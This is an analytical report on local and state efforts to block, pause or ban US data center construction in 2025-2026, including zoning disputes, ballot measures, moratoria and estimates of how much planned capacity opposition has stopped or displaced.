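According to Planet Detroit (2025), Saline Township's attorney, Fred Lucas, also warned that the plaintiffs might add a claim for damages. He said another Michigan township had recently been told to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, though he called that outcome rare. An award of that size would have cost Saline Township about $22,000 for each of its 2,277 residents.

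The township might have won, because refusing to rezone one farm excludes data centers from the whole township only if its rules leave no other place for them. It is also hard to say whether a county "needs" a data center that can serve customers hundreds of miles away. The two sides settled before a judge ruled on either point.

Kathryn Haushalter, who lives nearby, alleged that the board had failed to vote on the settlement in public, but a judge refused to let her join the case, Planet Detroit reported. The board later voted 5 to 0 to return the site to agricultural zoning. The board's lawyer said this would not stop the data center, according to The Sun Times News (2026), and the developer broke ground in June 2026. Other Michigan town leaders say in *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026) that they cannot keep data centers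 out either.

Pennsylvania's rule against excluding a lawful use is stricter, because the municipality must justify the exclusion and the developer does not have to prove that the area needs a data center. If the municipality loses, the developer may get to build on the site it chose.

A Pennsylvania town can reduce that risk by acting first. State law lets it declare its own ordinance invalid and take 180 days to correct it, during which developers cannot bring new challenges on the same grounds. Suppose the 300 MW developer chose a farm in a township whose ordinance did not provide for data centers. The township could use the 180 days to allow data centers in a suitable industrial district and keep the farm agricultural. If the developer sued first, the campus might end up on the farm.

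### Ending by-right approval

In September 2026, Prince William County supervisors voted unanimously to shrink the zone where data centers had been allowed by right since 2016. New data centers outside the smaller zone will generally need a special use permit, as Lewis reports in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

The change does not affect data centers that are already built, under construction or covered by an existing site plan. Exemptions like this partly reflect the law of vested rights, which lets owners finish some projects under the old rules. States disagree about when the right begins:

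- In Virginia, the owner needs a significant government approval for a specific project, must rely on it in good faith, and must take on extensive obligations or substantial expenses.
- In Michigan, the owner generally needs a permit and must have begun substantial construction.
- In Washington State, a complete building permit application is usually enough.

Suppose the Virginia supervisors rezone the farm for the 300 MW campus, and the developer then buys the land and orders $50 million of electrical equipment. If voters replace three supervisors the next year, the new board probably cannot reverse the rezoning. The developer would not be protected if it had spent the money before the vote, because it would have had no approval to rely on.

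A county that debates a change for months gives developers time to file plans under the old rules. But the county may still control other things the project needs, such as a substation. The Prince William board rejected a Dominion substation on Vint Hill Road the same night it ended most by-right approvals. Dominion said such projects serve homes and hospitals as well as data centers.

### Moratoria

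By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Most of these moratoria give officials time to write standards. In June, Charlotte's city council unanimously adopted a 150-day moratorium, and dozens of other local governments in North Carolina had adopted their own over the previous six months (Thomae 2026, *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments*).

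The legal basis for local moratoria varies widely by state. North Carolina lets localities adopt them but generally exempts projects that already have a building permit, so Charlotte's pause probably does not stop a data center that American Tower was already building there. Maine allows moratoria of up to 180 days at a time, and a town can extend one if it is making progress on the underlying problem. Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled in 2001 that a township could not suspend development applications, because no statute gave it that power. Hill County, Texas, may also lack the statutory power to pause development.

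The US Constitution is less of an obstacle. In 2002, the Supreme Court ruled that 32 months of building bans around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require the government to compensate landowners. But the justices suggested that courts should be more skeptical of a pause longer than a year.

Developers whose applications are already pending when a moratorium passes have more reason to object. In August 2026, two companies sued Gibraltar, Michigan, in federal court, alleging that the city's moratorium had unlawfully halted their application (Petrus 2026, *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*). They want to build a 100 MW data center on a former steel plant site (Allnutt 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). The moratorium lasts one year (CBS News, *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials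 of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium*).

Many developers can wait out a moratorium. A 150-day pause would use up only a fifth of the 300 MW developer's two-year land option, but a one-year pause followed by a 12-month zoning review would use up all of it. If the locality has not adopted new rules when the moratorium ends, the developer can apply under the old ones.

### Permanent bans

In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers from the city by 10,321 votes to 1,362, with 88 percent in favor. The ban is part of the city's general plan, and only another public vote can remove it, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

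The dispute began with a proposed 50 MW data center that would have paid the city about $5 million a year in taxes. The developer withdrew the project after months of opposition, so the ban will affect only later proposals.

This ban would be harder for a developer to challenge than one in Pennsylvania. California courts generally ask whether a land-use restriction reasonably serves the welfare of the region, and in 2013 the state supreme court upheld the city of Riverside's ban on medical marijuana dispensaries. A landowner would also have difficulty winning compensation, because the land can still be used for other purposes. The state legislature could override the ban, but a developer might find it easier to build in another city.

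### Voter approval in Port Washington

On April 7, 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved an ordinance that requires a referendum on any new tax increment district with project costs or a projected base value above $10 million. In these districts, a city uses the growth in property tax revenue to pay for roads, pipes or incentives. The ordinance does not ban data centers. Residents were angry about a $15 billion campus that Vantage Data Centers is building there for OpenAI and Oracle, and about the tax district the city created to support it. The vote was 2,710 to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, calls the vote the first of its kind.

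Business groups had sued in January to keep the measure off the ballot. Judge Adam Gerol refused to block the vote and dismissed the case on October 19 (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*). The groups are confident that a higher court should review the ruling. They point out that Wisconsin law already sets a process for tax districts, with public hearings and a review board, and a court could decide that a city may not add a referendum to it. But residents have a helpful precedent from 2003, when the state supreme court allowed a proposed ordinance in the village of Mount Horeb that would require referendums on expensive public construction projects.

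The ordinance applies only to future tax districts, so it cannot stop Vantage. Residents also sued over the existing district, which they said would pay the developer more than $458 million over 18 years. The city replied that Vantage was paying $175 million up front for infrastructure and that no other taxpayer's money was involved. Judge Gerol dismissed that case in September, according to Schulz (2026) in *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*. Construction can continue, but in December a judge awarded damages to a neighbor because the city had mishandled a request for records about the campus, according to Gaul (2026) in *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns*.

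A developer could avoid Port Washington's referendum by paying for its own infrastructure. The rule Grove City, Ohio, adopted in November is harder to avoid because it requires voter approval for the development itself. It covers projects that use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The 300 MW campus would use less than half the threshold for water but far exceed those for land and power.

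### The votes of November 3

Voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests on November 3, 2026, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, an analysis for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Some news counts differ. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes Fortune's figure of 45 measures. Ballotpedia's total breaks down as follows:

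| Type of measure | Contests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | All passed |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centers | 12 | All passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | All passed |
| Zoning for unincorporated areas | 2 | Both passed |
| Voter approval for certain developments | 2 | Both passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Passed |
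| Advisory question opposing data centers | 2 | Both passed |
| Advisory question supporting data centers | 7 | All failed |
| Rezoning or permission for data centers on particular land | 5 | All failed |
| Terms for a village's talks with a developer | 1 | Failed |
| Extra review of large developments | 1 | Failed |

Nine of the 41 measures were advisory and changed no law. Without them, voters favored limits in 31 of 32 contests.

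The lopsided results do not represent the whole country. Ohio held 21 of the contests and Illinois seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Four of Ohio's were in Wilmington, where voters rejected rezonings for one proposed $6 billion data center. Many measures reached the ballot because opponents gathered signatures, so places where residents were content with data centers were less likely to vote. Trapnell lists five outright bans in Ohio and Ballotpedia three, possibly because Ballotpedia treats bans with narrow exceptions as partial.

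The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against extra reviews for large projects. The proposal would have required independent experts, a public hearing and written findings (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). It would not have affected the data center Applied Digital already had approval to build there, and the mayor objected to treating the vote as a referendum on data centers.

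By mid-November, voters had favored limits on data centers in 46 of the year's 47 contests, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two measures allowing up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction, according to Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. Including those measures, voters favored limits in 46 of 49 contests. The Clarksville measures concerned financing, so rejecting them would not have directly stopped the data center.

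On December 8, Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium. A week later, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on banning data centers that need 25 MW or more. More than 700 residents petitioned for the Mandan vote after Stark Power proposed a $3.4 billion project, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026).

### When residents cannot vote on zoning

The US Constitution allows voters to decide zoning questions. In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio city's rule that 55 percent of voters had to approve any rezoning. But state law and local charters determine which questions can go on the ballot. Many states allow referendums on legislative decisions, such as rezonings, but not on administrative ones, such as permits. New Jersey does not let voters adopt or repeal zoning ordinances.

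In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of a 2,615-acre data center zone needed 15,611 valid signatures to force a referendum and submitted 21,029. Developers argued that under the county charter, the zoning ordinance was not a "law" that voters could overturn. A judge agreed, according to Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*. In Independence, Missouri, a judge kept a data center's tax incentives off the ballot.

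Small mistakes can also end a petition. Ballotpedia reports that the town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures against a 600-acre campus because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the land. That decision led to lawsuits.

A council can avoid a referendum by repealing the ordinance that residents are challenging. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against data center rules they considered too weak, and the council repealed the rules. The mayor noted that the council could pass them again at its next meeting.

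### Winning on procedure

Opponents have won some of their biggest court cases over how officials voted, rather than over the harm a data center might do. The Prince William Digital Gateway would have put 22 million square feet of data centers beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. Supervisors approved the rezonings in December 2023 after a hearing of about 27 hours. A homeowners' association, the American Battlefield Trust and residents sued.

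A judge voided the rezonings in August 2025 because the county had not given proper public notice, and Virginia's Court of Appeals unanimously agreed on March 31, 2026. The county and one developer, Compass Datacenters, dropped their appeals in April. The other developer, QTS, withdrew its appeal on July 2, ending the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

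The county could have corrected the mistake by publishing new notices and voting again. The lawsuit succeeded partly because it lasted long enough for the county to stop defending the project. The courts left in place the 2022 plan amendment that had cleared the way for data centers in the area, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). Another developer could cite the amendment in a new application but would still need a rezoning.

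Google may recover more easily in Botetourt County, Virginia. On November 23, 2026, a judge halted construction of its campus there because supervisors had approved a key agreement without properly identifying it on their agenda. The county must hold a public hearing before it acts again. Three of the five supervisors who voted for the agreement are still on the board, and the head of a Virginia open-government group said the outcome "may ultimately be the same," according to All Virginia News' *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County* (2026).

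Opponents sometimes lose these cases. On November 6, a judge in Illinois dismissed a challenge to Sangamon County's zoning approval for a large data center, Raju (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses data center lawsuit*.

### What would outlast a determined developer

The most reliable way to block a data center in Virginia is still an ordinary refusal to rezone, which needs no new ordinance and which judges rarely overturn. But if the 300 MW developer can extend its land option, it can apply again after a year or wait for an election. It needs only one approval, because a later board probably cannot reverse the rezoning once the developer has spent heavily in reliance on it.

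A later council can repeal a ban that was adopted as an ordinary ordinance. Only voters can lift Monterey Park's ban, so it is likely to last longer than a council's refusal would. Grove City's approval rule is also likely to last longer if the council cannot repeal it on its own. Both measures depend on state law continuing to allow them.

In Michigan and Pennsylvania, a town would be safer if it allowed data centers in a workable industrial district, with a special use permit and the kind of strict industrial rules that Walko and Skovdal recommend. Some data centers could still be built, but the 300 MW developer could no longer argue that the town had excluded data centers, and would have a much weaker case for building on the farm.

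## How much construction local opposition has stopped or moved

In the first nine months of 2026, developers canceled at least $260 billion of planned US data centers after local opposition, according to the highest of several counts. Many of those projects were speculative, and some developers have proposed similar ones nearby. Opposition seems to have reduced the capacity due to open in 2026 by a few percent at most. The loss could be larger in later years, because most projects that counties refuse now would not have opened until 2028 or later.

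### The main counts

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI research company 10a Labs, counts data centers that opponents have blocked or delayed. Its analysts search local news, government filings, petitions and social media, partly with language models, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025). The project's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones for the two years to March 2025.

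The totals then grew quickly. For 2025, Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives at least $156 billion in one place and $152 billion in another. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in three months. The total fell to 45 projects and $68 billion the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

Heatmap Pro, the data service of Heatmap News, counts only projects that developers canceled after local opposition. It found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. The 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 GW. In the first quarter of 2026 it counted at least 20 cancellations, totaling 3.5 GW, which Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) describes as a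 record. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (October 2026) reports more than $260 billion in cancellations for the year, about half of it from July to September.

The climate company Relae, which keeps a third count, found 16 cancellations worth $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, presumably an error for $271 billion.

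| Count | Period | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 projects, $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Canceled | 25 projects, 4.7 GW |
| Heatmap Pro | January to September 2026 | Canceled | $260 billion |
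| Relae | July to September 2026 | Canceled | 16 projects, $64 billion |

### Why the totals differ

Much of the difference comes from how Data Center Watch uses the word "delayed," which covers any project whose timetable has slipped because of opposition, a lawsuit, a longer review or a temporary refusal, as long as the developer is still seeking approval. The delay can be short. A data center in Santa Clara, California, lost five months. In Powhatan County, Virginia, the planning commission deferred a $3 billion, 300 MW campus in July 2024, and the county approved it by three votes to two that October, but the delayed total includes the full $3 billion.

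Other delays turn out to be permanent. Readers in early 2025 could not tell which ones from the total delayed value in that first report. The $24.7 billion Prince William Digital Gateway made up more than half of that value, and its developers abandoned it in 2026.

Estimates of cancellations alone also differ. For the third quarter of 2026, Heatmap Pro's figure of about $130 billion is twice Relae's. The two sources may have found different projects or valued the same ones differently. Heatmap thinks its own total is too low because planned investment is disclosed for only about 60 percent of projects. Published values for a single project can change. Planet Detroit put the data center in Saline Township, Michigan, at $7 billion in 2025, while Fortune (2026) put it at $16 billion. The higher figure may include the servers.

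Researchers must also decide why a project did not go ahead. Official refusals are on record, and McLaren reports that local governments stopped 11 of Relae's 16 projects, seven by denying them and four through zoning bans. The developers of the other five withdrew. Withdrawals are harder to explain because a developer that faced angry residents may also have lost a tenant or learned that the grid connection would take years, and it has little reason to give a full account.

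*Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a typical case with mixed causes. Natelli Investments withdrew a 250 MW project in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and petitions, but blamed a zoning ordinance change that had delayed construction. Data Center Watch itself warns that attributing delays only to opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape." Exponent goes further, saying that local groups had not opposed several of the large projects on the blocked list. This seems to be a misreading, because the list describes local opposition to all six.

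### Speculative and repeated proposals

A developer can announce a data center before it has land, financing or a grid study. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks construction with permit filings and satellite images, and sells forecasts based on them. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, its analysts Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that US utilities have more than 1,000 GW of large-load requests in their queues. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing over 410 GW of requests, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. The analysts consider 311 GW of that to be "phantom" demand. Gizmodo reported that Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, expects developers to finish only about 10 percent of current projects.

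Speculative proposals inflate the gigawatts that opponents seem to have stopped, but not necessarily the share. Suppose developers have announced 100 GW of data centers but would build only 10 GW. If opponents stop 5 GW of the announced projects, and those projects were as likely to be built as the others, the country loses 0.5 GW, or 5 percent of what developers would have built. The share lost is smaller only if the stopped projects were less likely to be built than the others.

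Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opponents often defeat rezonings for speculative projects but rarely stop projects that have funding. The four Indiana counties they name as having adopted moratoria had no data centers. But counties usually vote on a rezoning early, when even a serious project may not have ordered equipment or signed a grid agreement. The 300 MW project would look speculative by that standard, although its developer has an option on the land and a utility willing to connect it.

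Repeated proposals also add to the totals. If a developer withdraws a project and proposes a similar one nearby, Data Center Watch counts the second one as a new project. Provident Realty Advisors withdrew a $1.3 billion data center from Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024. It also proposed one in Burns Harbor, the next town, and withdrew that in October. The report lists one as blocked and the other as delayed, though Provident may have meant to build only one.

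### Compared with what developers plan to build

From January 2025 to March 2026, Heatmap Pro recorded canceled data center projects totaling about 8.2 GW. That is two-thirds of the roughly 12 GW that the data firm Sightline Climate expected to open in the United States in 2026, 5 percent of the 167 GW that S&P Global expects data centers to need by 2030, and less than 1 percent of the capacity in the utilities' queues. These comparisons are all imperfect, because the canceled projects would have opened over several years and many requests in the queues won't lead to a completed project.

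In January 2026, opponents were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centers, or 13 percent, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*. Heatmap Pro's records suggested that about 40 percent of projects that face sustained opposition are canceled. Together, these figures imply that opposition would stop about 5 percent of planned projects.

A separate count gives a similar result. In December 2025, Egan, writing for the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, reported 1,697 active US projects due to start construction between 2025 and 2027, worth slightly over $1 trillion. The firm was also tracking 112 canceled or delayed projects worth about $58 billion, or 5 percent of the combined value of both groups. Some of those 112 may have been canceled or delayed for reasons other than opposition.

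The share has probably risen since then. According to Heatmap, projects worth roughly $1 trillion faced local opposition by October 2026, and about half of the projects that had met opposition that year had been canceled. Cancellations of $260 billion would be about 25 percent of Egan's pipeline if it had stayed the same size, but developers have proposed many more projects since December, so the true share is likely lower. A range of 5 to 20 percent seems reasonable.

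Some published percentages are much higher because they measure how often protests succeed and leave out the hundreds of data centers that nobody protested. In the spring of 2025, for example, opponents blocked or delayed 66 percent of the protested projects tracked in Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*.

Comparing blocked projects with annual spending can also mislead. The credit rating agency Moody's expects six large technology companies to spend $785 billion on capital investments in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Fortune calculates that blocked projects equal 8 to 20 percent of a year's spending. But a campus takes years to build, so only a small part of a canceled project's cost might have fallen in 2026. The companies can also spend the money elsewhere.

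### Where refused projects go

If a developer rebuilds a refused project elsewhere, the refusal displaces computing capacity instead of reducing it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The six blocked projects in Data Center Watch's first report offer some evidence:

- Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, in May 2024. Three months later it announced a similar one near Buckeye's airport, with the mayor's support.
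- DC Blox withdrew a 195,000-square-foot data center in Henrico County, Virginia. In February 2025 it proposed a building a third of that size on the same site, on land that did not need rezoning.
- Provident tried Burns Harbor after Chesterton and withdrew again.

The report describes no new attempt by the other three developers. The six projects were worth $17.8 billion, and Tract's made up 79 percent of that. If Tract's second project is worth as much as its first, developers have revived about 80 percent of the blocked value in new proposals. Without Tract, the figure is about 4 percent. Six projects are far too few to estimate a national rate, and the project announced in Buckeye is not yet a working data center.

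All three developers looked for new sites near their original ones. A developer refused by one county has little reason to leave the state, let alone the country, as long as another county with available power will take the project. Texas is an obvious destination because most of its counties cannot refuse a rezoning. Gizmodo reported that Heatmap Pro's 2025 survey found no cancellations there due to local opposition.

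Large companies prepare for refusals by buying land in several places. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers increasingly withdraw before a vote, so that opponents elsewhere cannot point to a public defeat. The developers then find a friendlier county, change the design, or move to former industrial land or an unincorporated area where they need fewer approvals. Knuhtsen and colleagues do not say how often this works.

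Following each developer also misses cases in which a competitor supplies the capacity instead. Suppose a cloud company had planned to rent the whole 300 MW campus. If the county refuses the rezoning, the company might rent from another developer that already has land and power, and so get its computing capacity even though the first developer lost its project. Such replacement could be common if there are more proposed sites than tenants.

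### A model of lost and delayed capacity

The share of planned capacity that is permanently lost is *b*(1 − *r*), where *b* is the share that local governments refuse or opponents force out, and *r* is the share of that lost capacity that any company rebuilds elsewhere. If *b* is 10 percent and *r* is 70 percent, the permanent loss is 3 percent of planned capacity.

Rebuilding takes time, and the delay reduces capacity more when the industry is growing fast. If capacity doubles every year and every project opens three months late, capacity at any date is what it would otherwise have been three months earlier. That is 2^(−0.25), or 84 percent, of the level without the delay, a loss of about 16 percent. If only a tenth of projects are late, the loss is about 1.6 percent.

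US data centers' electricity use grew by about 22 percent in the year before Heatmap Pro's January survey, far slower than doubling every year. At 22 percent annual growth, a three-month delay would lower capacity by about 5 percent if it affected every project, and by about 0.5 percent if it affected a tenth of them. Computing power can grow faster than electricity use because newer chips do more work with the same power.

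If capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year and the rebuilt projects open *d* years late, the total loss from both effects at a given date is *b*(1 − *r* × *g*^(−*d*)). The table assumes a delay of one year (*d* = 1).

| Share refused | Share rebuilt | Permanent loss | Total loss, 22% annual growth | Total loss, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 1.7% | 3% |
| 10% | 70% | 3% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
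| 20% | 80% | 4% | 6.9% | 12% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 11.8% | 15% |

If capacity doubles every year, a 6.5 percent shortfall from local refusals puts the industry about five weeks behind. If capacity grows 22 percent a year, the same refusals cause a smaller shortfall of 4.3 percent, but it takes about 11 weeks to make up.

The length of the delay can matter as much as whether a developer builds elsewhere. If the 300 MW developer moved to another county and had to wait five more years for a grid connection, the move would add almost nothing to national capacity in the meantime. A company with a second site already in a utility's queue might lose only a few months. Slow grid connections lengthen the delay a county's refusal causes, at least for developers without a backup site.

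The model probably overstates the loss in the next year or two, because it applies the same refusal rate to data centers that opened before opposition grew. Even if capacity doubles every year, only half of it will be new after one year, so the loss will be about half the figure in the table. The model also assumes that developers could have found the chips, power and equipment for every project that opponents stopped.

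### Power, equipment and chips

That last assumption is doubtful. If chips are scarce, a company that loses one site can install the same chips at another, and total computing capacity may not fall. Moody's considers chip shortages a bigger constraint than local opposition, according to Fortune.

Waits for grid connections and electrical equipment also delay projects. Grid connections now take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and some large manufacturers of transformers and similar equipment have no free production slots for three to four years. One transformer component can take three to five years to arrive. The country loses more capacity when a refused site already has power, because such sites are hard to replace.

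Ordinary construction problems also cause delays. The developer of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months, but suppliers delivered late and the cooling equipment took longer to install than expected. SemiAnalysis estimates that the work took 10 or 11 months. That is still fast for the industry, so a project can seem long delayed because its original schedule was unrealistic.

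Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, faces local opposition and other problems. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that customers would get the first capacity in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect that to happen in 2029.

The project first sought air permits for two gas plants, each with emissions just below the 250-ton threshold for a major source. State regulators received about 7,155 comments, ordered a public hearing and moved their target date for a decision from April to July. Oracle then replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which pollute less but still needed a new gas pipeline. The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and FERC opened a full review. Public opposition slowed each step, but the pipeline accounts for most of the expected delay.

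Up to half of the data center projects due to open worldwide in 2026 could face delays because of power constraints, equipment shortages and community opposition, according to a February 2026 Sightline report covered in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11 GW of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reject that forecast because they think Sightline relied too much on publicly announced projects with unrealistic dates. Sightline counted about 5 GW under construction in the United States for 2026, but SemiAnalysis counted more than that for the two largest cloud companies alone. Over the six months to June 2026, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of year-end North American capacity by about 1 percent for data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those that developers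 lease to tenants.

This is the best available estimate of the effect on capacity, though SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in defending its forecasts. The revisions cover delays of every kind, so opposition probably caused only part of them, unless faster construction elsewhere hid a larger loss. But the forecast stops at the end of 2026, and a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to opening. Developers were already building most of the capacity due in 2026 when refusals became common. SemiAnalysis places most early-stage projects in 2028 or later, and about half of the $260 billion in cancellations came after it published its estimate.

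## From local refusals to state and national limits

A developer refused by one county can usually look for another nearby. A statewide moratorium removes that option within the state, and a national one would remove it across the country. New York has paused state permits for large data centers, and Texas did so for about eight weeks. Congress is not close to passing a national moratorium. Even if it did, limiting data center construction would not necessarily cap how much computing companies can do.

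### Maine's vetoed moratorium

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium. Its bill, LD 307, would have paused data centers above 20 MW until November 2027, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research group in New York. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026. She supported a pause but wanted an exemption for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay.

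A town of fewer than 5,000 people lost hundreds of jobs and more than $1 million in tax revenue when the mill closed in 2023, MultiState (2026) reports. Local authorities unanimously approved the data center after nobody spoke for or against it. LD 307 would have overridden that decision. A statewide moratorium prevents towns from approving data centers and so limits local control, much as West Virginia's law does by preventing counties from rejecting them.

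South Dakota lawmakers also considered a moratorium, but instead passed a law that stops the state from limiting local power to regulate or ban data centers. Developers there can still look for a county willing to approve their projects.

By June 8, 2026, legislators in 14 states had proposed moratoria, and only the bills in Maine and New York had passed. Size thresholds ranged from 1 MW in Virginia to 100 MW in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin, and four bills had none.

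### New York's executive order

Local protests helped build support for a pause in New York. In May 2026, more than 350 residents of Lysander, near Syracuse, came to a town board meeting to oppose a 300 MW data center, and the board adopted a six-month moratorium. On June 3, hundreds of people attended a meeting about another 300 MW project in Tonawanda, and their Assembly member responded by promising to cosponsor moratorium legislation.

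The legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act the next day. The act would pause state permits for data centers of 20 MW or more for one year, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Newsday reported that construction unions had tried to block the bill, arguing that it would lead to job losses and keep driving data centers elsewhere long after the pause ended.

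Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill. On July 14 she issued Executive Order 62, which applies only to data centers that can use 50 MW or more. One of her staff said the bill was complicated and the order was the fastest way to act, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

Hochul told the Department of Environmental Conservation, which issues state environmental permits, to stop processing discretionary permits for these data centers unless it had found the application complete before July 14. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide study of data centers' effects on electricity, water, air and noise. ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62* explains that the study has a clear legal basis in the State Environmental Quality Review Act.

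Hochul's power to hold up permits in the meantime is less certain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) discusses whether a governor can suspend permit processing this way and whether the order amounts to a new regulation adopted without the usual rulemaking. Developers that have already invested heavily might also claim vested rights.

The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It also does not affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can go ahead. If the 300 MW project were in New York, its 120 diesel generators would probably need such a permit. The developer could not avoid the order by splitting the campus into smaller buildings, because facilities on the same site or adjoining sites count together.

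A one-year pause, like a long zoning review, might cause the developer to lose its land option without delaying the campus's opening. The Tonawanda project was already on hold in June because of a backlog at the state's grid operator.

The pause could last longer than a year. In her press release, Hochul said "up to one year," but Phillips Lytle (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline for the study. The Department of Public Service must publish a white paper by February 12, 2027, but that paper concerns grid connections.

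*New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the legislature's stricter bill was on its way to Governor Hochul on December 2. If she signs it, New York will also pause permits for data centers between 20 and 50 MW.

### Texas stops and restarts permits

Governor Greg Abbott called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" in November 2025. On August 3, 2026, he ordered regulators to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any could move forward, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) attributes about 90 percent of 474 GW of new power requests to data centers. That is about 427 GW, or 35 times the nearly 12 GW waiting in New York, though developers will never build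 most of the Texas capacity.

On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental commission to stop issuing permits to data centers. He lost the November 3 election to Democrat Gina Hinojosa. Ten days later, his office told the commission that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and permits had resumed by November 16, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*.

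Hinojosa had predicted that Abbott would lift the pause right after the election. The timing supports her suspicion, but Abbott had always tied the pause to the completion of state audits.

She has promised an "immediate moratorium" on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) lists her conditions: an end to subsidies and nondisclosure agreements, proof from companies that households will not pay more for electricity or water, and a say for Texans in whether data centers come to their communities.

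Hinojosa may find a pause harder to impose than Abbott did. A Texas governor appoints the members of the environmental and utility commissions but has limited power to tell them how to decide. Abbott's appointees serve staggered six-year terms, so many will still be in office when Hinojosa takes over in January 2027.

A long pause in Texas would matter nationally because about a quarter of planned US AI construction is there. If the pause stopped all of those projects and developers rebuilt 70 percent of the capacity in other states, the country would permanently lose 7.5 percent of its planned capacity. If other large states also paused and developers could rebuild only 30 percent of the Texas capacity elsewhere, the loss from Texas alone would be 17.5 percent.

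### The national moratorium bill

In December 2025, more than 230 national, state and local organizations asked Congress for a national moratorium on approving and building data centers, according to Northey and Clark (2025), in *Trump goes to war with states over AI*. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose one. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It had nine Democratic cosponsors that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

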